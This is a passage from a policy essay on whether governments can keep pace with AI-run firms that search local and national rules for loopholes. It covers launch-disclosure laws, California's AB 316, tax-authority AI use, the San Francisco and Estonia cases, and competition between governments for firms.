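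Disclosure is in principle a good answer to simultaneous launches, because it restores the warning that a staged expansion would have given. A state could require any company that plans to open in more than fifty towns within a month to notify a state office first. This would work even if nobody had found the loophole the company was using, because the size of the launch would trigger the requirement.

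A firm that searches thousands of local codes for gaps will also search the disclosure law, and may avoid its definition of a reportable launch by using 25 companies that each enter forty towns. A rule against splitting launches would help if officials could connect the companies. The tax disclosure laws also rely heavily on professional advisers, who have reputations to protect. A firm that develops its schemes with its own software has no outside adviser to report it.

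Honest firms would bear much of the burden. Every online shop opens in thousands of towns at once by having a website, so a badly drafted rule would flood the state office with notices of harmless launches. Advisers who fear a penalty may also report ordinary arrangements. If O'Keefe and Frazier are right that software will do such paperwork cheaply, the burden will shrink, but officials will still have to work out which notices matter.

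### California's ban on blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a firm from arguing in court that its AI caused a harm autonomously, but expressly preserves other defences. Suppose an AI-run firm sends a cleaner to the wrong house, and the cleaner throws out the owner's papers. If the owner sues, the firm can't defend itself by saying that its scheduling software chose the address without human involvement. It can still argue that the mistake was unforeseeable, that something else caused the loss or that the cleaner was partly at fault.

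The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, reports that two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The bill's final text largely addresses that concern.

The act probably changes few results for now. The committee knew of no defendant who had won with the argument, and plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case. The act does save them from litigating the point for years. However, it governs lawsuits over harm to a plaintiff, so it adds little for a city that wants to close an unlicensed business. The lack of a licence is usually sufficient grounds for closing it.

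### Governments that already use AI

Governments use AI far more to find violations and sort documents than to look for loopholes. TaxProf Blog's *AI Use Helps UK Tax Authority Recover About £8 Billion Annually* (2025) reports that, according to a senior British official, AI helps the tax office recover at least £8 billion a year. That total doesn't show how much the office would have recovered without AI.

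American tax officials told GAO, the audit office of Congress, that they use AI tools to help build criminal cases. GAO found that some of these tools were missing from the agency's inventory, and that more than a quarter of the entries didn't explain the expected benefit. FedScoop reports that the Treasury listed 129 uses of AI, up from 54 in 2024, and that 61 of the 129 were at the IRS.

A proposed law would test one of these uses more carefully, through an IRS pilot to detect fraudulent and badly prepared tax returns (House Ways and Means Committee, *H.R. 9501 AI Tax Integrity Act of 2026 One Pager*, 2026). Auditors would have to report how much money the pilot recovered and how accurately the software identified fraud, which is the kind of evidence the British figure lacks.

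Legislatures mostly use AI for their own paperwork. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes several examples. The Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments and flag possible filibusters. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies is expanding a program that classifies legislative documents. A British government tool sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. New Zealand has only tested software that drafts explanatory notes for bills.

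Virginia went further in July 2025, when its governor ordered a pilot in which AI agents would review the state's regulations, according to the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51*. The pilot aimed to reduce the burden of regulation, and software that searches for rules to remove may not find gaps in the rules that remain.

### San Francisco and Estonia

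San Francisco's experience with STARA, a legal research tool, shows that a fast search may save little time. The tool found 528 reports that city law requires officials to write, including one on newspaper rack zones, although the city had removed all the racks. According to City Attorney David Chiu, his staff then asked each department which reports it still needed, and in June 2025 he proposed deleting 140 and changing 34.

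City supervisors passed the resulting ordinance only in July 2026, by seven votes to four. It ran to 362 pages, and Mission Local (2026) reports that the supervisors had postponed an earlier vote because several of them couldn't understand all the changes. One supervisor used Claude to understand it. Another objected that audits of the city's surveillance technology would happen every five years instead of annually. In the last two weeks, the board restored some of the reports, including ones on domestic violence and sexual harassment. The delay therefore had some value, since a quicker vote would have abolished those reports.

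Estonia repaired a real loophole much faster. In December 2025 its parliament changed the gambling tax, and the new text mentioned games of skill but left out games of chance. Online casinos would therefore have paid no tax in 2026, and *From Slip-Up to Solution* puts the cost at about €2 million a month. Parliament corrected the law in February.

Accounts differ on who noticed the mistake in Estonia's online casino tax law. SBC News' *Estonia inadvertently abolishes online casino tax* (2026) credits Aivar Kokk, a member of parliament, while Stokel-Walker reports that a member of the public had built an AI tool that flagged the problem. The case is therefore weak evidence that AI finds such mistakes before people do. The prime minister, Kristen Michal, has since encouraged parliament to consider checking bills with AI, and Liu and colleagues likewise suggest using loophole searches to audit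 rules for weak points, but both ideas are still proposals.

Estonia repaired its error quickly, but casinos still had to be asked to pay voluntarily for the missing weeks, according to SBC News (2026). This was also an easy case, with one parliament, one national law and a mistake that nobody wanted to defend in public, whereas a firm with thousands of satisfied customers would defend its loophole.

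### Can governments keep up?

Optimists argue that governments can keep up with firms that search for loopholes by machine, provided they adapt in time. Governments have several advantages that a firm can't buy:

- They set the rules of litigation, and could send disputes about loopholes to a specialised tribunal with short deadlines.
- They can require a licence for a whole activity, which leaves a firm less room to invent a lawful way round the rules.
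- A rich national government can outspend most firms, and might keep the best AI models for its own use.
- They choose when to publish a rule, so they can test it in private for months, and they can amend it later.
- They could use AI to make broad standards predictable. A firm might ask official software how a judge would probably apply a standard to its plans.

Firms have advantages of their own. They can adopt new software in a week, while an agency may need a year to buy it. Legislatures and courts are slow by design. Firms can read the rules that governments publish while keeping their own plans private. A firm needs only one gap that works, and the profits from it can pay for the next search. Much of the law has also gone largely untested, because hiring a lawyer to look for its weak points cost more than most people could gain.

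Some of the government advantages look weaker on inspection. Keeping the best models out of private hands would do little to stop firms from finding ordinary loopholes, since even a small free model found many of them in SocioHack. Secret drafting conflicts with the public hearings that many legislatures and councils must hold, and those hearings sometimes catch errors. Licensing every trade would stop many loopholes, but it would also make honest tutors wait for permission. Software that predicts judges' decisions would help only if judges agreed to be bound by it or it was almost always right. A hostile firm could also query it thousands of times to find the limits of what it allows.

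Needing only one legal gap also helps a firm less once it has launched. Before the launch, a government would have to find every gap to be safe. Afterwards, it has to close only the one the firm is using. Launching in a thousand towns reveals that gap to officials in all of them. The firm can look for another gap, as the model in SocioHack did after each patch, but a real firm would have to move its customers and workers to the new arrangement each time.

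Speed is a more serious problem. Estonia took about two months to correct its mistake, and San Francisco took more than a year to pass mostly routine changes. An emergency order can stop a business while lawmakers work, but only if an official has the power to issue one and the firm has broken an existing rule or poses a recognised danger. A firm that is using a gap lawfully may have broken no rule and pose no recognised danger.

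The optimistic conclusion is therefore plausible for a few national laws where a loophole would be harmful enough to justify private testing, strict licensing and a specialised court. It is much less convincing for the ordinary rules of 38,704 American local governments, many of which have no full-time lawyer. A state office could do much of the work for them by surveying all its towns' codes with the same sort of tool a firm would use, warning them about a shared gap, and asking the legislature to close it everywhere with one statute. The office could tolerate errors better than a firm could, because a false alarm would take an hour of a lawyer's time, whereas a firm that relied on a false gap would be operating illegally. The towns would lose some of their independence, as they did with ride-hailing.

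### When governments compete for the same firms

A government may be able to stop a firm and prefer not to. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, describe dealings between governments and technology companies as a game with three steps:

1. A government decides whether to regulate conduct on its own territory.
2. A company complies, leaves or moves the regulated activity to a more lenient country while still serving customers in the stricter one.
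3. The government tolerates the move or extends its law to activity abroad.

They call the company's move evasion, although it can be lawful. Google, for example, scanned books in the United States, where copyright law allowed it, and made the results available in Europe, where the scanning might have been illegal. The third step can also be lawful and effective. After an American appeals court ruled that Microsoft didn't have to give investigators emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires companies based in the United States to hand over data under a warrant wherever they store it.

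Attempts to regulate companies within one country can end with no regulation, with compliance, with some companies complying while others escape, or with companies leaving. Lancieri and colleagues expect escape to be hardest for businesses with large physical assets, which the state can seize, and easiest for digital services. But regulators can also use a company's product to detect violations. Airbnb has to show customers where its homes are, so a city that bans short-term rentals can search the listings automatically. A town can likewise find a cleaning app through its local advertisements.

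Governments that compete for companies have a reason to stay lenient, because a company that moves to a lenient country brings jobs and tax revenue while customers elsewhere bear the harm. Lancieri and colleagues cite Ireland, whose low taxes and light regulation attracted technology companies and led Luxembourg and the Netherlands to match its incentives. The fees Delaware could collect from AI-run companies give it a similar reason to be lenient.

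The competition can then end in four ways, depending on how much governments disagree and how much companies gain from selling one product everywhere:

- Each government keeps its own rules, and companies adapt to them at little cost.
- Governments agree on common rules because the differences have become too expensive.
- Companies adopt one strict government's rules worldwide. Apple did this with phone chargers after the EU required a standard socket.
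- Each government insists on its own rules whatever the cost, and some companies leave.

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold designed the model for countries regulating AI, but it also helps in analyzing AI-run firms in other industries. If software can cheaply adapt a service to each of a thousand rulebooks, a firm has less reason to follow the strictest rules everywhere or to support common ones. Strict cities' rules would still protect their own residents but would spread less to other places. For AI itself, Lancieri and colleagues predict that countries will insist on their own rules where the stakes are highest and cooperate selectively elsewhere.

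Towns have fewer options than countries. They can't extend their laws to a company in another state, and their own state may take away their power to regulate it if the state wants the business. States have more power, but a state that earns fees from AI-run firms has little reason to join a lawsuit against them. In the Kalshi case, 39 states cooperated in asking the Supreme Court to hear it because each wanted to keep control of gambling within its borders. A firm that spread its profits among a dozen friendly states and did its harm elsewhere might never face so many opposing states at once.
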